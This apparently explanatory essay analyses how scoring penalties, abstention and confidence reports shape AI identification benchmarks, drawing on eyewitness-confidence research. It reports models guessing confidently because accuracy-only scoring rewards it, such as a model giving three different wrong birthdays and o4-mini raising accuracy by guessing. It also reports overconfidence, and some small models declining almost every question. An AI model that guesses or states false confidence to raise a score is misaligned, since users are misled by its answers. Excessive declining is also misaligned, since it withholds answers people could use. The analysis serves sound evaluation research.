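p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining scores zero. If λ is 0, any chance of being right justifies a guess. If λ is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If λ is 3, the threshold is 75%, because it takes three right answers to offset one wrong answer. For someone who considers a poisoning 999 times as bad as a good mushroom dish is good, the threshold is 99.9%.

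Declining can also do harm, for example when a border officer delays a traveller whose passport is genuine. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining loses k points, answering gives the better expected score when the probability of being correct is above (λ − k) / (1 + λ). With λ at 3, a 1-point penalty for declining lowers this threshold from 75% to 50%.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two test-takers scores higher. In Video SimpleQA, people got 59.0% of a sample of questions right and 18.5% wrong, while OpenAI's o3 got 66.3% right and 33.6% wrong on the full set. With no penalty, o3 is ahead. If each wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1), people score 40.5 points per 100 questions and o3 scores 32.7. People move ahead of o3 when the penalty reaches about half a point.

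The threshold works only if a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's actual chance of being right. On WorldVQA, Gemini 3 Pro was right at most 56% of the time when it stated at least 95% confidence. If it had applied the threshold to its stated confidence with λ at 3, it would have answered all those questions and lost an average of at least 0.76 points per question.

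### The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, which is the same as setting λ to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. They compare a model that always admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The model that guesses gets some extra questions right and loses no points for its wrong guesses, so it ranks higher. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

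Such scoring also favours specific answers over vague ones. Kalai and colleagues compare a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less useful but more likely to be true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, presents a later version of the argument. It reviews ten influential tests and finds that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. It also reports an experiment with four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions in text. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

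The table shows how this check changed the results. The paper reports scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The last column gives the penalty above which the check improves the score.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Check pays if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.53 |
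| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.30 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A company that wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave the check out, even though it would improve all four models' scores if each mistake carried a penalty of little more than half a point.

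The contrast is even clearer between two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but when both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's 4.6-point lead in accuracy therefore came from guessing more often, which also produced 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

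o4-mini also had the lowest calibration error on Visual SimpleQA, the 2025 set of questions about images. The two results come from different tests, but they are compatible. A model that rarely declines may still state low confidence when someone asks for a number.

### Would different scoring change the models?

OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true in principle, since a model that always abstained would never be wrong. Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder, and critics doubt that new scoring rules would be enough to achieve this.

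Xing, in an article that ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation, objects that users want confident answers to any question and that checking for uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. The consistency check in the *Nature* paper supports the second point, since it calls the model three times for each question. On Xing's view, companies would have commercial reasons to keep their models guessing even if every test penalised mistakes.

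Ravikumar supports new scoring but says it is necessary, not sufficient. On one index that already sets λ at 1, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Test scores are also only one influence on a model. Developers can train models directly to be more honest, and Ravikumar accepts that such training has already narrowed the gap.

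Using the penalty as a training reward creates another difficulty, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). Suppose a model answers nearly everything and is wrong so often that it loses points on average. Training then lowers its probability of answering, which the paper writes as

probability of answering = σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

where v is a quantity that training adjusts. The effect of a small change in v is proportional to σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)). When the model answers half the time, this is 0.25, but when it answers 1% of the time, it is only about 0.01. Training can therefore push the model into declining almost everything and then have little power to bring it back. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakens for the same reason.

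Another proposal is to state the penalty in the question so that the model can decide when to answer. In the *Nature* experiment, the four leading models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but they were still overconfident. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Small models' abstention rates may depend on the prompt's wording and not on the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased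 it.

A model that declines often can therefore look cautious without being selective. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When the prompt required it to answer them, it got 32% right. Declining all 483 scores better than answering all of them, because with λ at 1 the answers would have lost 36 points per 100 questions. But declining them also lost about 155 right answers, many of which a model better able to tell when it was right would have kept.

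Moon got better results when the models did not decide for themselves whether to answer. A model first answered the question and then, in a new conversation, judged whether that answer was correct. Moon took the probability it gave to "correct", adjusted it using marked answers, and kept the original answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. It scored 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 when the models made the decision using the "I abstain" line.

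That advantage depended on having marked answers from the same set of questions. When Moon tuned the probability adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less famous subjects, the method answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than declining every question.

All these experiments used text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading multimodal models on 2,079 examples, including questions made unanswerable by changing the picture or the text. With ordinary prompts, the models rarely abstained. They did so when the picture or text was missing, but when it was damaged or contradictory, they tried to interpret it and answered anyway. This is worrying for visual identification, because users are much more likely to upload a blurred photograph than to leave it out.

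### How WorldVQA marks doubt and vagueness

WorldVQA's marking instructions sort replies into correct, incorrect and unattempted. They would lead to the following marks for a picture of a Bichon Frise:

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| "A Bichon Frise" | Correct |
| "A dog" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not sure, maybe a Maltese" | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Unattempted |
| "Please search the internet" | Unattempted |

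The reply "a dog", which is true but vague, gets a worse mark than a suggestion to look elsewhere. A wrong guess gets the same mark whether the model expresses doubt or confidence, and a correct guess should count as fully correct even if the model expresses doubt. A model therefore gains nothing by expressing doubt unless it declines to answer.

Zhou and colleagues defend the strict marking of vague answers because they want to measure whether a model can give the exact name, and a model could otherwise score well by replying "dog", "flower" or "building". The prompt also asks for as much detail as possible. These are good reasons to mark strictly in a test of knowledge, but strict marking makes the results harder to interpret as a test of honesty. The researchers report that models often gave general words such as "flower" in the nature and culture categories, so low scores there reflect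 some true but vague answers as well as false names.

The same marking affects the calibration results. If a model answers "a flower" with 99% confidence, WorldVQA counts the answer as a highly confident mistake, even though it is true. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the answers marked wrong were true but vague, so some of the overconfidence they measured may come from the marking.

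### Guessing to raise an F-score

WorldVQA also reports an F-score, which should discourage both wild guessing and excessive caution. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the harmonic mean of the share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on those questions. For GPT-5.1, which attempted 83.7% and got 29.3% of those right, that would give 43.4. The published score is 26.7, which instead matches the harmonic mean of overall accuracy (24.5%) and accuracy on attempted questions (29.3%):

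F = 2 × 24.5 × 29.3 / (24.5 + 29.3) = 26.7

The other models' scores fit this formula too. If a model attempts T of N questions and gets R right, its overall accuracy is R/N and its accuracy on attempted questions is R/T, so the formula simplifies to

F = 2R / (N + T)

Now suppose the model guesses at one more question, with a chance p of being right. On average, the top of the fraction rises by 2p and the bottom rises by 1. The score goes up if

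2(R + p) / (N + T + 1) > 2R / (N + T)

which simplifies to

p > R / (N + T) = F / 2

A guess therefore helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For GPT-5.1, that threshold is about 13%, the same as if each wrong answer lost only 0.15 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, with an F-score of 47.5, it is about 24%. The incentive to guess is thus strongest for the models with the lowest scores, but even a model with a nearly perfect score would gain from guessing when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

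GPT-5.1 declined about 489 of the 3,000 questions outside the people category. If it had guessed at all of them and got 15% right, it would have gained about 73 right answers and 416 wrong ones. Its F-score would have risen from 26.7 to 26.9, but its score with λ at 1 would have fallen from −35 to −46 points per 100 questions.

The next table applies the penalties to the published results for six models. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

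| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 47.5 | −4.6 | −108.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | 46.8 | −5.3 | −108.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | 37.5 | −23.0 | −142.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | 28.7 | −38.6 | −171.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | 26.7 | −34.7 | −153.1 |
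| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 23.5 | −53.0 | −206.0 |

GPT-5.2 beats its predecessor GPT-5.1 on accuracy and F-score, but GPT-5.1 scores higher under either penalty because it declined to answer more often. Of the answers GPT-5.1 did give, 71% were wrong, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they say it answered only when certain.

Every model in the table would have scored higher by declining all the questions. This doesn't mean the models are useless for identifying what is in a picture, because Moonshot had removed many questions that leading models could answer, and the prompt contained no warning that mistakes would lose points.

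### Trading detail for accuracy

A model that can't tell a Bichon Frise from a Maltese can still be sure that it is looking at a dog. In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause, Berg and Fei-Fei worked out how an image-recognition program should choose between a specific answer and a safe one. They valued each right answer by how far it narrows the possibilities:

information = log₂(all possible kinds / kinds the answer still allows)

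Information is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a program can identify 1,024 species of bird and is given an image of a warbler.

| Answer | Species it still allows | Information if right | Chance of being right | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 | 10 bits | 40% | 4.0 bits |
| Genus | 4 | 8 bits | 60% | 4.8 bits |
| Family | 64 | 4 bits | 90% | 3.6 bits |

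Naming the genus gives the most information on average. If the user needs more accuracy, the program can add a constant to the information value of every answer before multiplying by the chance of being right. With a constant of 10, the values become 8.0, 10.8 and 12.6, so the program names the family. Deng and colleagues' method searches for the constant that produces the accuracy the user wants. This method, like the threshold for guessing, depends on good estimates of the chance of being right.

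Counting bits treats all distinctions between species as equally valuable, which is often wrong. A genus name is enough to warn someone about to eat a wild mushroom if the genus includes deadly species, but a birdwatcher who wants to record a rare warbler needs to know which species it is.

People make similar trades when they answer from memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) rewarded participants for right answers and penalised them for wrong ones. When participants could leave questions blank, a larger share of their answers was right, but they gave fewer right answers in total. Heavier penalties made them more selective, which did not happen with the small models in Moon's experiment. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) let people choose between a precise and a coarse answer, such as a narrow or wide range of years. People tended to give the precise answer when they were confident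 enough in it and the coarse one otherwise.

### Accuracy from species up to phylum

Biology is a good place to measure what a coarser answer is worth, because every species belongs to a genus, family, order, class and phylum. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on photographs of 96 animal species, some from the nature website iNaturalist and others from automatic cameras in the wild. Accuracy was 37–44% for the species and 77–80% for the order, a much broader group.

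The penalty rule shows when the broader answer is worth giving. Take 40% as the chance of naming the right species and 78% as the chance of naming the right order. With λ at 1, naming the species loses 0.2 points on average. If a right order is worth v points, naming it earns

0.78 × v − 0.22

Naming the order is better than declining if v, the value of the order relative to the species, is more than 0.28. With λ at 3, v has to be at least 0.85, and most users would probably prefer that the model declined. The calculation assumes that a wrong order does as much harm as a wrong species.

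A less specific answer helps with some mistakes more than others. The models identified mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, usually because they confused them with another species in the same genus. Naming only the genus would have fixed most of those errors. The models identified aardvarks correctly 17.1% of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals, so naming a broader group would have helped much less.

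When the models had to name a species without a list of options, 5.9% to 9.6% of their replies were names of species that don't exist. In the sample with the wider range of species, about two-thirds of these names combined a real genus with an invented species. If the genus was right, naming only the genus would have been a correct answer.

The study also shows that scoring can hide the difference between not knowing an answer and not giving one. The smallest model gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions about pictures from the automatic cameras, and Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues marked these replies as wrong. They acknowledge that this scoring exaggerates the lead over the weaker models held by BioCLIP, a specialist program that always picks an option.

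Bio-VQA, the benchmark that also covered animal matching, tested its 18 open models on the same kind of question, with a separate question about each rank for 100,000 pictures of animals, plants and other organisms. The table compares the models' average accuracy with the score for always giving the most common answer. The fourth column shows how much of the gap between that score and 100% the models closed. BioCLIP-2 is a newer version of the specialist program.

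| Rank | Average of 18 models | Always the most common answer | Share of the gap closed | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 50.0% | 45% | 92.5% |
| Class | 54.5% | 10.0% | 49% | 87.4% |
| Order | 54.1% | 11.1% | 48% | 82.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 6.0% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 3.5% | 22% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 0.1% | 12% | 54.4% |

The high score for phylum is less impressive than it looks because half the pictures showed chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. A program that always answered "Chordata" would be right half the time, and three of the 18 models did worse than that. A coarser answer is useful only if it tells the user something they couldn't have guessed. By this standard, the models did about as well on class and order as on phylum, and accuracy fell only at the finer ranks.

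BioCLIP-2, the specialist program, had two advantages in the comparison: it chose from a fixed list of names, and it had trained on the collection that supplied the pictures. Still, its lead widened at finer taxonomic ranks. A user who needs the exact species may do better with a specialist program than with a vague answer from a chatbot.

Rayeed and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses, using a measure called Wu–Palmer similarity:

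similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared group / (depth of the answer + depth of the truth)

If phylum has a depth of 1 and species a depth of 6, naming only the right genus scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 6), or 0.91. Naming the wrong species in the right genus scores 0.83, and naming only the right family scores 0.80. The correct genus should score higher than a wrong species, but here the wrong species also scores higher than the correct family. For mushrooms, that could reward a dangerous mistake over a harmless lack of detail, because the score measures how close an answer is on the taxonomic tree, and a user's risk may depend on something else.

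Neither study let the models decide how specific to be. The researchers either chose the rank or calculated accuracy at broader ranks from a species name. The results show how much accuracy a model could gain by giving a coarser answer, but not whether it would do so when unsure and name the species when it knew it.

### Witnesses who say "don't know"

A witness who picks nobody from a lineup may believe the culprit isn't there or may be unable to tell. A confident "he's not there" is some evidence that the suspect is innocent, but "I can't tell" doesn't indicate either guilt or innocence. If police offer no "don't know" option, some unsure witnesses will reject the lineup and others will guess.

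Weber and Perfect (2012) found that screening out witnesses who used an explicit "don't know" option made the remaining identifications more accurate. Judging whether the option is worthwhile also requires counting the correct identifications it prevents. To illustrate with the 30 invented witnesses from Wixted and Wells, suppose everyone with a confidence of 1 or 2 out of 5 had said "don't know" instead of picking someone.

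| | All 30 witnesses pick | The 14 least confident say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks of the culprit | 16 | 11 |
| Picks of an innocent suspect | 6 | 2 |
| Picks of a filler | 8 | 3 |
| Suspect picks that are right | 73% | 85% |

The option prevents four false identifications and loses five correct ones. It is worthwhile if a false identification does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and many people would accept that trade. The legal maxim that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer implies a λ of 10 and a threshold of 91%. However, the maxim refers to convictions, and an identification is only part of a case.

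A low-confidence pick can be more useful than a "don't know" because the people who have to act on it can decide how to use it. In the experiments that Wixted and Wells pooled, even witnesses' least confident picks of a suspect were right more than 60% of the time when half the lineups contained the culprit. Detectives could treat such a pick as a lead to check, and a court could give it little weight.

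Confidence scores help users spot doubtful answers only if the model gives those answers lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro reported near-certainty for most of the names it gave on WorldVQA, so its users would have had few low scores to go by. Letting the model abstain could help them if it abstained on the names it was most likely to get wrong.

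## Hedged words and the people who read them

If a chatbot calls a mushroom "probably a chanterelle", the reader has to work out how much doubt "probably" conveys. American police officers have the same difficulty because they usually ask witnesses to describe their confidence in their own words. Most laboratory studies use numbers instead. Prosecutors have a reason to prefer words, because if a witness says "90%", the defence can use the other 10% to argue for doubt.

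### How sure is "quite certain"?

In *Interpreting eyewitness confidence*, Greenspan and Loftus (2024) asked people to turn witnesses' phrases into percentages. The table shows some answers from their first group of 72 participants.

| Phrase | Average reading | Standard deviation, in points | Readers who put it at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely certain | 93% | 16 | 91% |
| Quite certain | 73% | 24 | 57% |
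| Somewhat certain | 59% | 20 | 15% |
| Somewhat uncertain | 32% | 16 | 0% |
| Completely uncertain | 28% | 41 | 22% |

Only 60% of readers in one group and 53% in a second took "completely certain" to mean 100%. "Completely uncertain" caused the most confusion. Some 43% of readers put it at 0%, but 14% put it at 100%, perhaps because they misread it or responded to how emphatic it sounded.

Readers mostly agreed on the order of the phrases, but half of the second group thought "very certain" was stronger than "almost totally certain". Readers put "very confident" at 86% on average when a witness used it in their own words, but at 78% when the witness had chosen it from a five-point scale, perhaps because they could see that the witness had passed over "extremely confident".

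A percentage removes this kind of misunderstanding, and many witnesses offer one unprompted. *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence* (Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone, 2024) reports 132 different ways of expressing confidence in 1,099 statements from people who had picked someone from a lineup. About a third of the people gave a number.

Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, had 634 participants attempt 16 lineups each and report their confidence on a numeric scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Confidence predicted accuracy about equally well in all three groups. This result is compatible with the disagreement among readers, because a phrase can reflect a witness's memory well even if the officer who hears it misjudges what the witness meant.

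Wording may also carry information that a number leaves out. *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson, 2022) reports using machine learning to predict from witnesses' statements whether they had picked the right person. The statements improved on predictions based on numeric confidence and response time, and they were more informative when the witness was good at recognising faces. The witnesses in the study had also explained their confidence, which police don't usually ask witnesses to do, so some of the extra information may have come from the explanations.

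A follow-up, *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues, 2024), again found that words added information. It also found that numeric scales with many points predicted accuracy better than those with few, and recommended asking witnesses for both words and a number.

### Software that reads witness statements

A program can classify a phrase the same way every time, even when readers disagree about what it means. In *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton adapted the language model RoBERTa to sort statements into low (0–25%), medium (26–74%) and high (75–100%) confidence. They trained it on statements from witnesses who had also rated their confidence as a number, and counted a label as correct if the witness's number fell within its range.

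On 4,541 statements from four other datasets, the label matched 71% of the time, or 83% when the program only had to separate high confidence from the rest. No program could reach 100%, because witnesses use the same words for different numbers. "Pretty confident" may mean 80% to one witness and 60% to another. In the largest dataset, this variation limited any program to 85%, and RoBERTa reached 73%.

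The labels predicted accuracy nearly as well as the witnesses' numbers. In the two largest datasets, witnesses who gave a high number had picked the culprit about 85% of the time. Accuracy differed by more than 40 percentage points between confidence levels, and estimates from the program's labels were always within 8 points of those from the numbers. The numbers still added some information beyond the labels in both datasets. In the two smaller datasets, neither the numbers nor the labels predicted accuracy well, and highly confident witnesses were only about 13 points more accurate than the others.

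All of these witnesses had picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit, so the results don't show how the program would handle confident statements about an innocent suspect, the kind that lead to wrongful convictions.

The program also measures how vague a statement is. It gives a probability p to each of the three levels and calculates

vagueness = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The result is 0 if the program assigns all the probability to one level and 1.58 if all three are equally likely. A statement that ended "I am completely, 100% confident" scored 0.10. Another, from a witness who recognised nobody but thought the culprit might be there, scored 1.52.

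Among highly confident witnesses in the two largest datasets, those who spoke more vaguely were less accurate. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that vagueness could be a new indicator of accuracy, but their evidence that it improves on a numerical confidence rating is weak. After they controlled for each witness's exact rating, vagueness had a tiny effect in one dataset (p = .049) and no detectable effect in the other (p = .52).

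### When a reason makes a witness less convincing

Witnesses often explain why they are sure. In 183 real criminal cases, about 30% of witnesses mentioned a physical feature of the culprit. Such detail can make a witness less convincing. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, showed people lineups with the witness's choice marked in red. Some witnesses said only that they were certain, while others added a visible feature, such as "I remember his nose", or a reason that nobody else could check, such as "I would never forget him".

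When witnesses said they were 100% certain and gave no reason, participants estimated that the identification was 87% accurate. The estimate was 86% when witnesses gave a reason that couldn't be checked, and 64% when they cited a visible feature. Psychologists call this drop the featural justification effect. Confusion about how sure the witness was can't explain it, because "100% certain" is unambiguous.

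Dodson and Dobolyi attribute the effect to people looking at the nose and seeing nothing special about it. A further experiment supports this, since the effect was largest when participants saw the whole lineup, smaller when they saw only the chosen face, and smallest when they saw no face. Fair lineups may make the problem worse, because police choose the fillers so that nobody's features stand out. A witness may correctly recognise the culprit's eyes, but to a juror they look much like the eyes of the other five men.

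AI assistance can remove the featural justification effect for some people. In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?* (Kelso, Grabman and colleagues, 2024), 1,010 participants judged identifications by highly confident witnesses. Some got no help, and others saw an AI's estimate of the likelihood that the identification was correct, in one of three formats. The effect disappeared among participants who rated the AI as very useful, but remained strong among those who distrusted it. The researchers did not control who found the AI useful, so the result doesn't show that persuading sceptics of its value would remove their bias.

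The identifications in that experiment were all correct, so believing the witness more was always an improvement. A master's thesis, *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (Kelso, 2024), describes a second experiment that included mistaken ones. People could to some extent tell correct identifications from mistaken ones without help. The AI made them better at this when witnesses cited a feature or said they recognised the person, but not when witnesses said the person looked familiar.

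### What a model means by "I think"

A language model might use "probably" differently from people and still use it consistently. If it always wrote "probably" when it was 60% sure and "I think" when it was 80% sure, users could learn what it meant by each. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested whether 13 models were consistent in this way, using 11 sets of text questions, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

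The researchers told the models to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they repeated the question and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict that sentence. They averaged this confidence over all sentences that used a given phrase.

The models' average internal confidence was similar across different phrases. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of these averages with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for a small Llama model, and was 0.16 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's phrases averaged 80% internal confidence, their standard deviation would be only about 13 points. The models' internal confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 100%, so it varied far more than their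 phrases conveyed.

The meaning of a phrase also changed with the subject. For GPT-5, the average internal confidence behind a phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind new sentences using it to within 11 points on the same set, but only to within 26 points on other sets. Someone who learned what a chatbot's "I think" meant on history questions could badly misjudge what it meant on biology questions.

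For most of the models Liu and Cohan tested, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently from one set to another, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for one small Qwen model.

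Telling four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the phrases even harder to tell apart. The study compared the phrases with the models' consistency, which can be high even when their answers are wrong.

### How people respond to a model's hedges

In September 2026, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested whether hedges help people catch a model's mistakes (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person knew which piece was right but could not see what the model had picked. On its own, the model rarely expressed doubt and often just repeated the person's description.

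The researchers recruited 210 people in Britain to read the recordings and judge the model's moves from the player's position. They rated how confident the model sounded and chose whether to accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
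|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. A precise description helped a good deal without making the model sound less confident, because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for. A juror who hears "I remember his nose" cannot make such a comparison, because the juror never saw the culprit.

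The researchers wrote the hedges in both hedged versions. In the first, they used the right answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. No chatbot could do this, because it would have to identify its own wrong answers. In the second, they had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread widely enough across the pieces. The next table compares participants' responses to the hedged moves with those of people who saw the same moves described without a hedge.

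| Moves that received a hedge | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves, hedged using the right answers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves, hedged using the model's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Correct moves, hedged using the model's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The first of these drops was statistically significant (p = .014), but the second was not (p = .22). The researchers did not test the third separately because it involved just 13 moves. Across all correct moves, acceptance was 18 points lower with the model-based hedges than with descriptions alone, but this difference was not significant (p = .09). Poelitz and colleagues say that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their results suggest this but don't establish it, because no comparison showed that people judged significantly worse with these hedges than with none. The evidence that the placement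 of hedges matters is stronger. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves was significantly larger when the hedges appeared only on wrong moves (37 points) than when they followed the model's uncertainty (10 points).

The model-based hedges were poorly placed because the model's uncertainty could not distinguish wrong moves from correct ones. Its AUROC on these moves was 0.5, the same as guessing. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, since about 64% of all moves were wrong.

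If one person judged all 42 of those moves, the hedges would save them from accepting about 4.6 wrong moves and cost them about 4.9 correct ones:

wrong moves avoided = 29 × (0.57 − 0.41) = 4.6

correct moves lost = 13 × (0.87 − 0.49) = 4.9

Hedges reduced acceptance of correct moves more than wrong ones because the descriptions had already made people suspicious of many wrong moves. People accepted correct moves in this group 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones without hedges, but only 8 points more often with them. A badly placed hedge can therefore weaken judgements that people were already making well. The harm would be greater with a more accurate model. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, about nine out of ten of its hedges will cast doubt on a correct answer.

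This happened even though GPT-4.1 was well calibrated on average. Over all 554 moves, it gave its chosen piece an average probability of 55% and was right 53% of the time. Its AUROC on those moves was 0.65, which was better than on the moves in the experiment but still too low for the model to place hedges reliably.

The models became less accurate and more uncertain when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty hardly changed. They often moved most of their probability to one of the lookalikes and were almost as sure of it as they had been of the right piece. Hedges based on that uncertainty would give little warning that a model had confused two similar mushrooms.

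## How to design a test of confident identification

Suppose a birdwatcher gives a model a photograph of a warbler and a field-guide page showing six species. The model picks one and reports 95% confidence. No test described so far measures how often such an answer is right when the bird may be missing from the page. WorldVQA asked for confidence but had no target-absent trials, Bio-VQA included mismatched pairs but did not ask for confidence, and FaceNet had to choose a face even when the culprit was absent. The warbler can be the working example for a test that fills this gap.

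### Photographs of a bird that is not on the page

Half the trials should be target-absent. The quickest way to make one is to delete the right answer from an existing question, but the remaining options may look odd without it. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, used a neater method, filming the same staged attack with two different casts. A lineup with a man from the first film was target-present for people who had seen that film and target-absent for people who had seen the other.

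The warbler version needs two pages, A and B, with six species each, chosen so that every species on one page has a lookalike on the other. The model sees each photograph twice, in separate conversations, once with each page. It therefore can't tell from the photograph alone or the page alone whether the bird's species is on the page. If there are equal numbers of photographs of each species, a model that ignores the photograph and always picks the same name from a page is right in one in six of the trials where the correct species is listed.

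Several teams have built tests in which no option is correct, mostly by deleting the right answer. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed the right answer from 820 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They also dropped questions where a remaining option was nearly right, such as "colleagues" when the deleted answer was "friends". A model passed a pair only if it answered the original question correctly and declined to choose an option in the altered version. When the prompt did not mention that the answer might be missing, GPT-4V passed 49.0% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 passed 0.6%, though they answered 80.0% and 74.4% of ordinary questions correctly.

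Scoring both versions of a question together exposes a model that declines everything. When the researchers told CogVLM to answer "none of the above" if every option was wrong, it also gave that answer to most of the ordinary questions, and it got both versions right in only 3.8% of the pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to video in *When No Answer Is Correct*. The table shows results for four of the models they tested on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint.

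| Model | Right, with the answer present | Picks "none" when it is an option | Says "none" when told it may | Objects without any prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |

InternVL3 had the highest accuracy in the table but was the worst at detecting when the correct answer was missing. On a second set, with four options per question, eight of 11 models picked "none" less often than the 25% expected from random picking. The last column is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the prompt told them to select one of the options and they did. The main results also omit how often each model picks "none" when the correct answer is present, which is the check that revealed the problem with CogVLM.

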